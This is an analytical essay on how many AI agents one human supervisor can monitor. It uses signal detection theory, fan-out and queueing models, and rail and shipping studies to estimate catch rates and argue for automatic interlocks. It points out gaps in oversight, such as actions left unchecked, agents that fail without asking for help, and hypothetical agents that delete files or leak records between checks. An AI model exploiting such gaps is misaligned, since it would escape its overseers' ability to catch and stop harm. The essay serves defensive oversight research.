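# What one person supervising many AI agents can catch, and when automatic interlocks must take over

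## What a supervisory monitor does and how its performance is measured

In supervisory control, a person starts, watches and adjusts a process that a machine otherwise runs by itself. A ship's officer does this while the autopilot steers, as does an operator in a power station control room. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a US National Research Council workshop report, traces the name to an analogy with human staff. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results for the manager. In supervisory control, computers take the place of the staff. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes when necessary and learns from the outcome, then repeats the cycle. HFES, the professional society for human factors research, lists diagnosis as a further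 step between monitoring and intervening, which is useful because a person can notice that something is wrong well before knowing what it is.

Sheridan and Hennessy already allowed for one supervisor serving many automated systems. They accepted that when the systems are complex and partly autonomous, the supervisor cannot be aware of everything that happens in them.

A supervisory monitor is a person who watches automated systems work and may step in. Increasingly, those systems are AI agents. An agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or editing files, and chooses each action based on the result of the last. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that once agents run for hours or days, the human role shifts from commanding to supervising, and the supervisor's attention becomes the scarce resource.

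### Four jobs that share the name of oversight

"Human oversight" of agents can mean at least four different jobs. A person may watch the agents continuously and interrupt when something looks wrong. A person may approve or reject each action at a permission prompt, which the agent shows before it acts. A person may step in only when an agent asks a question or monitoring software raises an alarm. Or a person may review the finished work, such as code or a document.

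When a company promises that a human is in the loop, it matters which of these roles it means, because inattention has different effects in each. If someone who is watching stops paying attention, the dangerous action goes ahead. If someone who approves actions leaves the desk, the agent waits, but a person who stays and clicks yes without reading provides no protection. Someone who answers alerts never sees a failure that doesn't trigger one. A reviewer has the most time to think but can do the least to prevent harm, because the agent has already changed the files and sent the emails.

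People move between these jobs as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, which at that time asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions fully switched off approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Over a similar span, the share of the agent's turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9% (a turn is one stretch of work between stops). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy from approving actions to watching the agent. That seems right, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how often users detected failures. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing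 too much (17%). The agent also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it, so users were answering requests as well.

These four jobs are one way to divide the work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers, who set limits before the work began, planned jointly with the agent, monitored in real time and reviewed afterwards. Setting limits and joint planning can make dangerous actions rarer, but they do not help with the monitor's job of noticing those that remain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that one user commonly does several jobs at once, granting permissions, checking accuracy, judging safety and foreseeing consequences while trying to get their own task done.

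A supervisory monitor has to stop failures as well as notice them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that oversight must be able to stop an action, so a person who receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the consequential change is not a meaningful control. The useful measure of a monitor is therefore the catch rate, the share of real failures that the person both detects and stops.

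### Hits, misses and false alarms

For decades, signal detection theory has provided the standard vocabulary for the detection half of a monitor's job. The theory describes decisions under uncertainty, and Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) summarize it in *Beyond detection rate*. In the simplest case, a signal is either present or absent and an observer says yes or no. Here, the signal is a dangerous action by an agent. Objecting to a dangerous action is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Objecting to a safe action is a false alarm, and letting it through is a correct rejection.

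Sensitivity and response criterion separately determine how often each outcome occurs. The theory assumes that every action gives the observer some evidence of danger, and that dangerous actions give more on average, though the evidence from dangerous and safe actions overlaps considerably. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages and measures how well the observer can tell danger from safety. The response criterion, written c, is the amount of evidence the observer requires before reporting a problem. Two sentries with equally good eyesight can have different criteria if one fires at every rustle and the other waits to see a uniform.

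Both quantities follow from the hit rate H, the proportion of dangerous actions that draw an objection, and the false-alarm rate F, the proportion of safe actions that do. In the form that *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of perception and mental imagery, uses:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A higher c means the monitor is more reluctant to flag an action as dangerous. The table applies the formulas to three imaginary monitors, each of whom sees 100 dangerous actions and 1,000 safe ones.

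| Monitor | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 16 | 160 | 840 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 23 | 977 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 160 | 840 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Monitors B and C miss the same number of dangerous actions for different reasons. B distinguishes dangerous actions from safe ones as well as A does, but requires more evidence before objecting. C objects to safe actions as often as A does but catches far fewer dangerous ones, because C is worse at telling the two apart. Training C to recognize dangerous actions might help. It would do little for B, who needs a reason to object on less evidence and would then raise 160 false alarms, as A does.

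A hit rate alone does not explain why a monitor performed poorly. Skinner and Giesbrecht complain that research on sustained attention has relied on it for decades. When detections fall, a rise in false alarms means that sensitivity has dropped, while a fall in false alarms means that the person has become more reluctant to report a problem. If false alarms were already close to zero, they can hardly fall further, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart. Newer work on agents has the same gap. Anthropic's experiment on permission prompts, for instance, reported the share of dangerous commands that testers refused but not the share of harmless ones.

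The theory also simplifies by placing all the evidence on a single scale. That suits detecting a faint tone or a radar blip better than reviewing 400 lines of code, where a reviewer may miss a fault because they never read the line that contains it. For such work, d′ summarizes performance but hardly describes the reviewer's thinking.

### Warnings and interlocks

A warning alerts a person to a problem, but nothing changes unless the person acts. An interlock prevents or stops the unsafe action even if nobody notices it. Suppose a warning sounds for 95% of failures and the person responds correctly and in time to 60% of the warnings. Together, the warning and the person would stop 57% of failures. An interlock with the same detector and a reliable way to stop the action would stop 95%.

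Industry has long combined human supervision with automatic interlocks. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy described, extreme abnormalities electronically triggered the main safeguards, including high-pressure coolant injection. Operators took the follow-up actions and managed less threatening failures entirely by themselves. Similarly, automatic train protection on railways brakes a train that is going too fast if the driver does not.

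A permission prompt falls between the two. It halts the agent automatically, as an interlock does, but leaves the judgement to a person, so it protects against an absent supervisor but not a careless one. Since August 2026, Claude Code has by default used an action classifier in place of the prompt on most of its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how this model checks each action the agent proposes and blocks those it rates dangerous. The classifier counts as an interlock because it blocks actions without waiting for anyone to notice them. It has its own hits, misses and false alarms, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the limits that matter most, Foster favours a simpler safeguard: a small trusted mechanism outside the agent, such as a sandbox or a spending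 cap, that makes certain actions impossible whatever the agent proposes.

### How people run agents in late 2026

Most people who run several agents at once run only a handful. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who had long experience of running agents in parallel. Eight reported running three sessions at once, the most common number, and most worked with two to four. Their personal maximums ranged from three to eight, although one also described handing small, separate jobs to 20 cloud sessions. The participants were enthusiasts, so the ordinary developer probably runs fewer.

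Agents now work unattended for longer. At the start of 2026, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand exceeded roughly 45 minutes. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic, which sells the product, reports in *Running auto mode in production* that by August the agent was working nine times longer between interruptions with the classifier than under the previous default. The article also describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who keeps three or four sessions going and checks in when necessary. One night the engineer started an agent at 10 p.m., and it ran until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes to review in the morning.

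Far larger groups exist, mostly as experiments or at the companies that make the tools. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, set 16 agents to work on one program over nearly 2,000 sessions, without active human intervention. Willison (2026) reported on FastRender, a web browser that thousands of parallel agents built in a research project at the coding company Cursor. The highest figure comes from Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code, says there are days he...*, quotes him as managing "maybe a few hundred" agents that morning and thousands or tens of thousands on some days. This is one person's account, and "managing" that many agents does not mean watching them. Cherny also explained that other agents now do the prompting.

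### What trains and ships can teach, and where they differ

Researchers have been measuring how people supervise AI agents for only a year or two. Railways and shipping have a much longer record of people monitoring machinery that nearly always works, and accident investigators have documented what happened when it failed. Railways have also replaced some warnings with automatic protection, so we can examine what the change achieved.

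The comparison with trains and ships is weakest on what counts as danger. A train can go too fast or pass a stop signal, and a ship can run aground or hit something. These dangers are few and physical, and instruments can measure most of them as a speed, a position or a distance. An agent's actions are varied and take the form of text or code. In an example from Anthropic, sending a batch of code to a shared store may be routine if the store is private, but may leak company secrets if it is public. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible action sequences and failures in advance, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. The supervisor therefore has to review a long mix of reasoning, plans, commands and results, which often arrive faster than anyone can read.

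Agents are easier to control than trains in one respect, because software can hold an agent's next command for as long as it takes to check it, while a moving train needs distance to stop. Older industries such as rail are a fairly good guide to how well people sustain attention and how they treat a signal they have already answered many times. They are a poorer guide to how a machine should recognise danger, which an interlock for agents must also do.

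### An illustrative shift

A single invented case makes it easier to compare findings from such different settings. In it, one person supervises 20 agents, each taking 30 actions an hour. That makes 600 actions an hour and 4,800 in an eight-hour shift. If one action in 2,000 is dangerous, there are 2.4 dangerous actions in an average shift. The 20 agents match the largest number of sessions that any developer described to Long and colleagues. The other figures are assumptions, and the actual rate of dangerous actions will vary with the agent, its task and its permissions.

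## How many agents one person can attend to

In the invented shift, 20 agents take 600 actions an hour. Reviewing each action for ten seconds would take 6,000 seconds, but an hour has only 3,600. Each agent's 30 actions take 300 seconds to review, so one person could review everything that 12 agents do by never pausing, or everything that about 8 agents do by staying busy 70% of the time, a common rule of thumb. This calculation does not yet account for the monitor's skill. Ten seconds is also a short allowance, enough to read a one-line command but not to follow a long change to a program.

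Someone who takes on all 20 agents anyway has to either rush the checks or skip some actions. Rushing leaves six seconds per action with no rest, or about four seconds if the monitor is busy 70% of the time. A monitor who instead spends ten seconds on each check and stays 70% busy can check 252 of the 600 actions, or 42%. If the monitor picks those actions at random, even perfect judgment would catch only 42% of the dangerous ones, or about one of the 2.4 in an average shift.

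### How often to look

A monitor can do better than chance by looking where trouble is likely. In the 1960s the engineer John Senders worked out how a person should divide looks among several instruments, starting from a theorem of communications engineering. If a signal contains no frequency above W cycles per second, then 2W samples per second are enough to reconstruct it. A needle whose fastest swing takes ten seconds has a W of 0.1, so the observer must look at it every five seconds. If a look at instrument i lasts Dᵢ seconds, that instrument uses up a share 2WᵢDᵢ of the observer's time, and one person can keep up with the whole panel only if

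Σ 2WᵢDᵢ ≤ 1

If each look lasts half a second, the needle in the example takes up a tenth of the observer's time, and ten such needles take up all of it. Senders also recorded where people looked. People looked at the faster dials more often, roughly as the theory predicts, though they checked slow dials somewhat more often than necessary and fast ones less often than necessary.

The theory works because a needle moves smoothly, so its current position is a good guide to where it was a second ago and where it will be a second from now. Some agent failures also develop gradually. An agent that drifts from its task or runs up a bill does so over many minutes, and a person who checks every few minutes will notice. But an agent can also delete a folder between two checks and look normal at both. Such an action has no bandwidth from which to calculate a safe interval between checks, so the person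 must either see the action itself or rely on something else to stop it.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers came at the same limit from the machine's side, by asking how long a robot can do without its operator. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagine a simple robot that accepts a compass direction and travels until it meets a tree or a rock. While the user ignores it, its effectiveness declines. Its neglect time, NT, is how long it takes to fall below an acceptable level. The interaction time, IT, is how long the user then needs to get it going again. Fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep going, is

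FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

While the user spends IT seconds on one robot, the others run unattended. The user can attend to NT/IT other robots before the first needs help again, and the "plus one" is that first robot. The formula applies unchanged to the agents in the invented shift. Each agent proposes an action every 120 seconds, and the monitor spends 10 of those seconds reviewing it, so FO = 110/10 + 1 = 12, the same as before.

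Most of the growth in the number of agents per person comes from longer neglect times. When Anthropic replaced permission prompts with a classifier, its coding agent worked nine times longer between interruptions. Fan-out would rise almost ninefold too if each interaction took the same amount of time, but interactions usually get longer as well, as Olsen and Goodrich saw with robots. A robot that understood instructions in formal logic might run for a long time unattended, but writing the instructions could take so long that the user gained nothing. Similarly, an agent that has worked all night leaves more to review than one that has worked for two minutes.

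Olsen and Goodrich also point out that interaction is mostly thinking, and that each interaction takes longer as a person takes on more robots, because there is more to remember about where each robot is and what it was doing. Figures from someone running one robot will therefore overstate how many that person could run. They add that thinking is hard to time directly. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure how long the robots stay active and how many a person keeps going, then use the formula to calculate the interaction effort.

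The other reason matters more for safety. Neglect time depends on how effective the robot seems at the moment, and a robot can move toward its target at full speed while heading into a dead end. Similarly, an agent that copies customer records to the wrong place may be making excellent progress on its task. Its measured neglect time would then be long, and a supervisor who relied on that measure would leave the agent alone.

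### Waiting to be noticed

The formula also assumes that the operator turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that a vehicle spends waiting, WT:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not realized that it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of delay by having 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew themselves, and the operators changed the plans when circumstances changed. In most versions of the software, the operators also gave the orders to arm and fire.

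Operators took 82 seconds on average to deal with a drone's problem. Drones waited 35 seconds when they had to queue and 264 seconds when the operator didn't notice they needed help. The experimenters counted a need as unnoticed only when the operator was doing nothing else. Unnoticed needs accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. When the formula included the delays, the predicted number of drones per person in the harder sessions fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

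Even the most automated version, which armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, lost 36%. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule, but the operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real mission, so the proportions are more useful than the times in seconds. Still, the queue, which is the part engineers can calculate, did less harm than the operators' failure to notice.

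An agent that works for 58 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help has a fan-out of 58/2 + 1 = 30. If the supervisor takes 4 minutes on average to notice that the agent has stopped, the fan-out drops to 58/6 + 1, or just under 11. A loud notification would recover most of the loss, as long as the agent can detect that it is stuck.

### Why delays grow before the person is fully busy

Agents do not take turns to need help. Two may stop in the same minute and none in the next ten, and the supervisor cannot save up the idle minutes for later. The simplest model of a queue describes this with requests that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time. If S is the average time that a request takes and ρ the share of time that the person is busy, the average wait before the person turns to a request is

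W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Agents wait longer as the person's spare time shrinks, because that is when the person can clear a backlog. Going from 90% to 95% busy adds little work, but it halves the spare time and so roughly doubles the wait.

| Share of time busy | Average wait, 10-second reviews | Average wait, 2-minute questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 70% | 23 seconds | 4 minutes 40 seconds |
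| 80% | 40 seconds | 8 minutes |
| 90% | 90 seconds | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 190 seconds | 38 minutes |

Waits in a real queue can be shorter than in this one. If every request takes the same time to review, the waits are half as long. Agents that stop while they wait make no further requests, so 20 of them can never form a queue of more than 20, but they sit idle until they are reviewed. If the agents keep working while they wait, and the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, a dangerous action runs for an average of a minute and a half before the reviewer gets to it.

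The curve has no sharp bend at 70% or anywhere else. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization* (2011), trace the 70% figure to Schmidt's 1978 simulations of air traffic control, in which the average delay climbed rapidly as controllers went from 65% to 75% busy. Similarly, the average wait in the simple queue grows by about 60% over that range. Cummings and Guerlain found in 2007 that people redirecting cruise missiles did significantly worse above 70%, and Cummings and others found the same threshold in 2010 for people planning routes for several drones. This evidence is respectable but narrow, since two of the three results come from the same lead researcher.

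Lee and colleagues found no threshold in their own test. They asked 28 people with no experience of air traffic control to set the speeds of incoming aircraft so that none would collide. Errors rose in a straight line with busy time, from about 28% of decisions when people had been busy for a third of the time since the start of their last break to about 36% when they had been busy for nine tenths of it. Within each stretch of work, the busy share rose as the break lay further back, so time since resting may explain some of the extra errors. Still, a collapse in performance at 70% should have left some sign in the results. On the trend they found, someone who is busy 75% of the time makes only slightly more errors than someone at 65%. Planning for 70% is still reasonable because it keeps waits to a few times the length of a request.

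### When agents ask only when they are stuck

Most of this arithmetic no longer applies if the supervisor waits for agents to ask instead of looking at every action. The benefit depends on how often they ask and how long each answer takes.

| What reaches the person | Time per agent each hour | Agents at 100% busy | Agents at 70% busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, 10 seconds each | 300 seconds | 12 | 8 |
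| One question an hour, 5 minutes each | 300 seconds | 12 | 8 |
| One question an hour, 2 minutes each | 120 seconds | 30 | 21 |
| One question every four hours, 2 minutes each | 30 seconds | 120 | 84 |

Answering one hard question an hour takes as much time as reviewing all 30 actions, because the person answering must first find out what the agent was doing, which someone who had followed every action would already know. If the questions are easier, one person can serve all 20 agents and be busy just under 70% of the time.

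One person can supervise the larger numbers of agents only by leaving most of their actions unchecked. If each of 20 agents asks one question an hour, the monitor sees perhaps 20 of the 600 actions, and the agents have chosen which ones. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an autonomous ship that recognizes it cannot handle a situation and calls for help from one that has failed without recognizing it. Waiting for questions works only for failures that the agent recognizes, because an agent that is confidently doing the wrong thing does not ask for help.

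### One person and several ships

The shipping industry has had to decide how many ships one remote operator can supervise, because moving operators to shore saves little money if every ship needs its own. The usual proposal is six. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a version in which one operator watches up to six vessels in open sea with little traffic, inspecting each for about ten minutes every hour. With six vessels, these inspections fill the hour and leave no time to deal with problems. The review also notes that monitoring even one uncrewed vessel is difficult with current displays.

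MUNIN, a European research project on uncrewed ships, had a looser schedule in which an operator actively attended to each of six ships for five minutes, then passively watched them all for half an hour. In the master's thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, Arholm (2019) could find no account of how MUNIN chose that number of ships or tested it. Under either schedule, an operator attends closely to any given ship for at most a sixth of the time, so proposals for one person to supervise six ships rely on alarms for the rest.

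Arholm tested how many ships one person can monitor with 13 people, from maritime students to working mariners, at a Dutch research institute. Each watched one, three or six simulated ships, without audible alarms, through four half-hour sessions, three of which contained an incident such as a rudder failure or a vessel that suddenly appeared on the chart. The average reaction time was 37 seconds with one ship, 25 with three and 52 with six, but with about four people in each group, these differences could easily be chance. The groups also did not clearly differ in how close the ships came to one another. Participants with six ships did report a heavier workload and a poorer grasp of the situation than those with one. But a better self-reported grasp did not go with a safer passing distance in the incident where Arholm could compare the two. This suggests that supervisors' own sense of how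 many systems they can handle is poor evidence, even when it gives the only clear result.

In a larger experiment, people performed worse when supervising three ships than when supervising one (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024, *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*). The 32 participants, some navigators and some video gamers, watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes and then had to deal with two emergencies. In one, the automation noticed the problem and handed over control. In the other, the operator had to notice it and take over. They had either 20 or 60 seconds to respond. Participants also did worse with less time and without decision-support software. Watching for longer bored them but had only minor effects on performance, and the navigators did no better than the gamers.

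Cheng and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, used a simulation of an autonomous research ferry to estimate how much each factor contributes to failed takeovers. The time available mattered most, followed by the complexity of the task and whether the operator had advance warning. Experience again made no significant difference. Assigning more ships to each operator reduces the time available, since an operator who is looking at another vessel when the trouble starts loses part of the 20 or 60 seconds.

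Under time pressure, supervising three ships is measurably harder than supervising one, and supervising six feels harder than supervising one. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), which tests whether AI models can recognize hazards at sea, reports no known published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. The paper also uses two terms from the code for autonomous ships of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a particular autonomous or remote function is meant to work, and the operational envelope covers the abilities and limits of the ship as a whole. The number of ships alone doesn't specify these conditions or limits. The six ships were in quiet open water, and supervising six that all approach port in the same hour is a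 different task.

In practice, the number of ships each operator supervises has increased one at a time. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the Norwegian company Massterly obtained approval in July 2025 to run one vessel from shore and in October 2025 to run two per operator, and was testing further in early 2026. Even the three vessels in the headline are half the number assumed in proposals that exist only on paper.

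An operator on shore can lose track of a ship even when all the vessels involved are crewed. Before dawn on 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* collided with the tanker *Sola TS*, which had just left an oil terminal north of Bergen. On its way in, the frigate had reported to the traffic centre at Fedje, which was responsible for monitoring those waters. But the frigate was not broadcasting its identity, and the operator on watch did not mark it on the display. When the tanker's pilot asked which ship was coming towards them, the operator at first could not tell them, and only worked out shortly before the collision that it was probably the frigate.

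The frigate's own officers had a better chance than the traffic centre of preventing the accident, but they mistook the brightly lit tanker for something stationary. Norway's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that inadequate monitoring had left the traffic centre's operator without a proper overview, so the ships did not get timely information. They also faulted the system's functions for automatic plotting and warning. The delay seems to be the kind Cummings and Mitchell describe. It arose because the operator had lost track of the frigate and nothing on the display drew attention back to it, not because other ships needed the operator first.

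### Being on call and keeping watch

Ratios much higher than three machines per person are in use where the machines request help. In November 2023 Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, said that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time and that it employed roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars on the road. These figures fit the theory well. At 3%, 33 cars would occupy one person full time, and 15 to 20 cars would keep that person busy 45% to 60% of the time. But the assistants' job was to respond to the cars' requests, not to watch for mistakes the cars had failed to detect.

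The figures are lower when the person also monitors the vehicles. IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* summarizes research at Coventry University that settled on five vehicles per remote supervisor as a number that keeps the service efficient without overwhelming anyone. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators who help automated vehicles past road works, treats the maximum as an open question and repeats a problem from earlier work. If one of N vehicles needs its operator's full attention, someone else has to look after the remaining N − 1. In the worst case that takes N − 1 extra people, which eliminates the saving in staff just when a vehicle needs help.

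Bouanani, Sandabad and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Challenges of an Autonomous Ship Alarm Monitoring System*, propose a way to divide the engine alarms of a 12-ship fleet among three ranks of engineer. A third engineer looks after four ships, a second engineer six and a chief engineer all twelve. The software gives each alarm a deadline, ranging from 45 minutes for a minor fault to 10 for a serious one, with 3 minutes for a fault it cannot classify. If the engineer responsible will not get to an alarm in time, the software passes it up the ranks. In one of their scenarios, four ships raise alarms within 17 minutes and all three ranks end up at work. They have not tested the design with people. Counting only the chief engineer's twelve ships can also make the ratio look higher than it is, because the fleet has six engineers, or one for every two ships.

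Hardly any comparable measurements exist for AI agents. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 testing practices and concluded that agents add to their supervisors' load and leave them less time to intervene, because agents are opaque, change as they operate, and delegate to other agents. They left the question of whether a person can supervise such a system to later research, because answering it requires experiments on people.

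In a blog post looking ahead to 2026, the investor Tunguz admitted to barely managing four agents and losing track of which was doing what. That is close to the two to four sessions that most of the enthusiasts at Microsoft worked with. Tunguz also reported that very productive engineers run 10 to 15 agents by writing out each task in detail and reviewing the results once the agents finish, and that they throw away half of the work.

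By the fan-out formula, an engineer running 10 to 15 agents on tasks of about an hour has four to six minutes per task to write the instructions and review the result, with no slack. That is very little time for detailed instructions and a careful review. If each task takes the agent three hours, the engineer has 12 to 18 minutes, which is more realistic, at least for small changes. Either way, the engineer sees only finished work. Throwing half of it away shows that these engineers notice many faults, but it doesn't show that the half they keep is sound, or what the agents did along the way.

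The head of Claude Code has spoken of managing thousands of agents on some days. An eight-hour day split evenly among even a thousand agents leaves less than 29 seconds for each, which is enough time to read a one-line report that all is well but not to check whether it is true.

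## Why rare failures are missed even when someone is looking

A supervisor can look straight at a dangerous action and still let it pass. Psychologists have found three separate causes: people miss more the longer they watch, they want more evidence before reporting something they rarely see, and they check a machine less once it has proved reliable. These causes often occur together but need different remedies. For example, a break may restore a tired supervisor but does little for a rested one who has stopped checking.

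### Decline over a watch

During the Second World War, radar observers hunting submarines detected fewer of them as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he found that the decline began after only 30 minutes, as Marinakos, Sheridan and Multer (2005) recount in *Effects of Supervisory Train Control Technology on Operator Attention*. In Mackworth's best-known test, people spent two hours watching a pointer that moved one step round a blank dial every second. They had to respond whenever it made a double jump, which happened 12 times each half hour. They caught about 85% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 75% in the second, after which the rate hardly changed.

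Researchers have found the vigilance decrement, a fall in detection the longer someone keeps watch, in simulated cyber defence, partly automated train driving and industrial process control. Most laboratory studies show people a target every minute or so, far more often than most machines fail. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested people with a single automation failure in a whole session. People were more likely to miss it if it came late in the session, and if they had other tasks at the same time.

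One railway experiment also counted false alarms, so it could separate a loss of sensitivity from a shift in the response criterion.

### Watching a train drive itself

Marinakos and colleagues ran their experiment in a high-speed locomotive simulator at the US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center. The results cover 12 people, mostly university students rather than train drivers. After three hours of training, each made three 45-minute round trips. On one trip they drove manually. On another, a form of cruise control held the speed they chose, but they had to do the braking. On the third, full automation followed the signals and speed limits.

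Each trip included about two equipment failures. In each one, either a motor lost current, which showed on a gauge for 12 seconds, or a bearing began to heat up unusually fast, which showed for 20 seconds. Participants earned money for pressing a reset key in time and lost some for pressing it when nothing was wrong.

| Control | Caught, first 15 minutes | Caught, second 15 minutes | Caught, third 15 minutes | Caught in all | False alarms |
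|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 22 of 27 | 6 |
| Partial automation | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 18 of 27 | 3 |
| Manual | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 21 of 27 | 2 |
| Total | 22 of 27 | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 | 61 of 81 | 11 |

The three modes did not differ significantly. The gap between full and partial automation is 15 percentage points, but with so few failures its margin of error is about 23 points either way. In an earlier simulator study by Lanzilotta, with six failures per trip, the modes ranked in the same order, so the ranking may be real.

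Detections fell from 22 to 19 over the trip, a small and barely statistically significant decline. False alarms went from five to six and then to none. Because detections and false alarms both fell, Marinakos and colleagues concluded that participants' sensitivity had hardly changed but their response criterion had shifted. Participants could still recognize a failure, but they had learned how rare failures were and had become less willing to report one.

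That conclusion is plausible and agrees with earlier research, but it is based on just 11 false alarms. The study measured the criterion with an index that runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 whenever there are no false alarms, however many failures people catch. The jump from about 0 to 1 in the last 15 minutes therefore shows only that nobody pressed the key by mistake in that period.

The experiment also tested what people did when a car stalled on a level crossing ahead. They stopped closer to it under either form of automation than when driving manually, though the differences are statistically significant only on a one-sided test. The individual records mix feet and metres. After conversion to feet, the average stopping distances from the car were roughly 420 feet in manual driving, 280 under partial automation and 250 under full automation. The records also list three collisions, all under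 automation, but one of those entries also gives a stopping distance and may be a mistake.

The likely reason is that people under full automation had stopped following their speed. When the experimenters paused the simulation and blanked the displays, these participants misjudged the train's speed by about 8 miles an hour on average, compared with 6 in manual driving and 4 under partial automation. When a car appeared, they had to work out how fast they were going before they could decide how hard to brake. But knowing the speed wasn't enough, because people using partial automation knew it best and still stopped closer to the car than manual drivers did. One participant described having both hands off the controls and then having to jump from passive to active driving.

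When automation managed the speed, people kept better track of bearing temperatures, motors and the train's position, but they were less ready to take over in an emergency. Ten of the 12 said full automation was the least work, and nine said it was the most stressful. The sample was small, the trips were short, and none of the failures was a failure of the automation itself.

### When almost nothing is wrong

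People miss more targets when targets are rarer, even without a long watch, as we would expect if rarity makes people reluctant to report failures. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in a simulated baggage-screening task in which the rarer targets were no harder to see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

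Experts also show this prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and in drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. Targets can be rarer in real screening than in Wolfe's experiment. In cancer screening and airport baggage checks, well under 1% of cases contain a target, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

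The shift in criterion is partly a sensible response to the odds. Suppose a monitor wants to make as few mistakes as possible and counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If p is the share of actions that are dangerous, signal detection theory gives the best criterion as

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

If half of all actions are dangerous, the best criterion for a monitor with a d′ of 2 is 0, and the monitor catches 84% of the dangerous ones. If one in 100 is dangerous, the best criterion rises to 2.3 and the monitor catches only 10%. At the rate in the invented shift, one in 2,000, it rises to 3.8 and the monitor catches about one dangerous action in 400. Keeping the criterion at 0 is worthwhile at that rate only if a miss is about 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss that leaks a customer database may well be that bad, but a monitor who has to stop and investigate each false alarm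 deals with them all day and hardly ever experiences the consequences of a miss.

People move their criterion less than this formula implies they should, but workload moves it in the same direction. The next table shows what a monitor with a d′ of 2 would achieve in the invented shift if they could look at all 4,800 actions.

| Criterion | Dangerous actions caught, of 2.4 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
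| 0 | 2.0 | about 760 |
| 1 | 1.2 | about 110 |
| 2 | 0.4 | about 6 |

Checking 760 harmless actions for a minute each would take almost 13 hours, so nobody could keep a neutral criterion through an eight-hour shift. Giving the monitor better evidence would help more than making them more willing to object. If better evidence raised d′ to 3, the monitor could catch half the dangerous actions while raising the same six false alarms.

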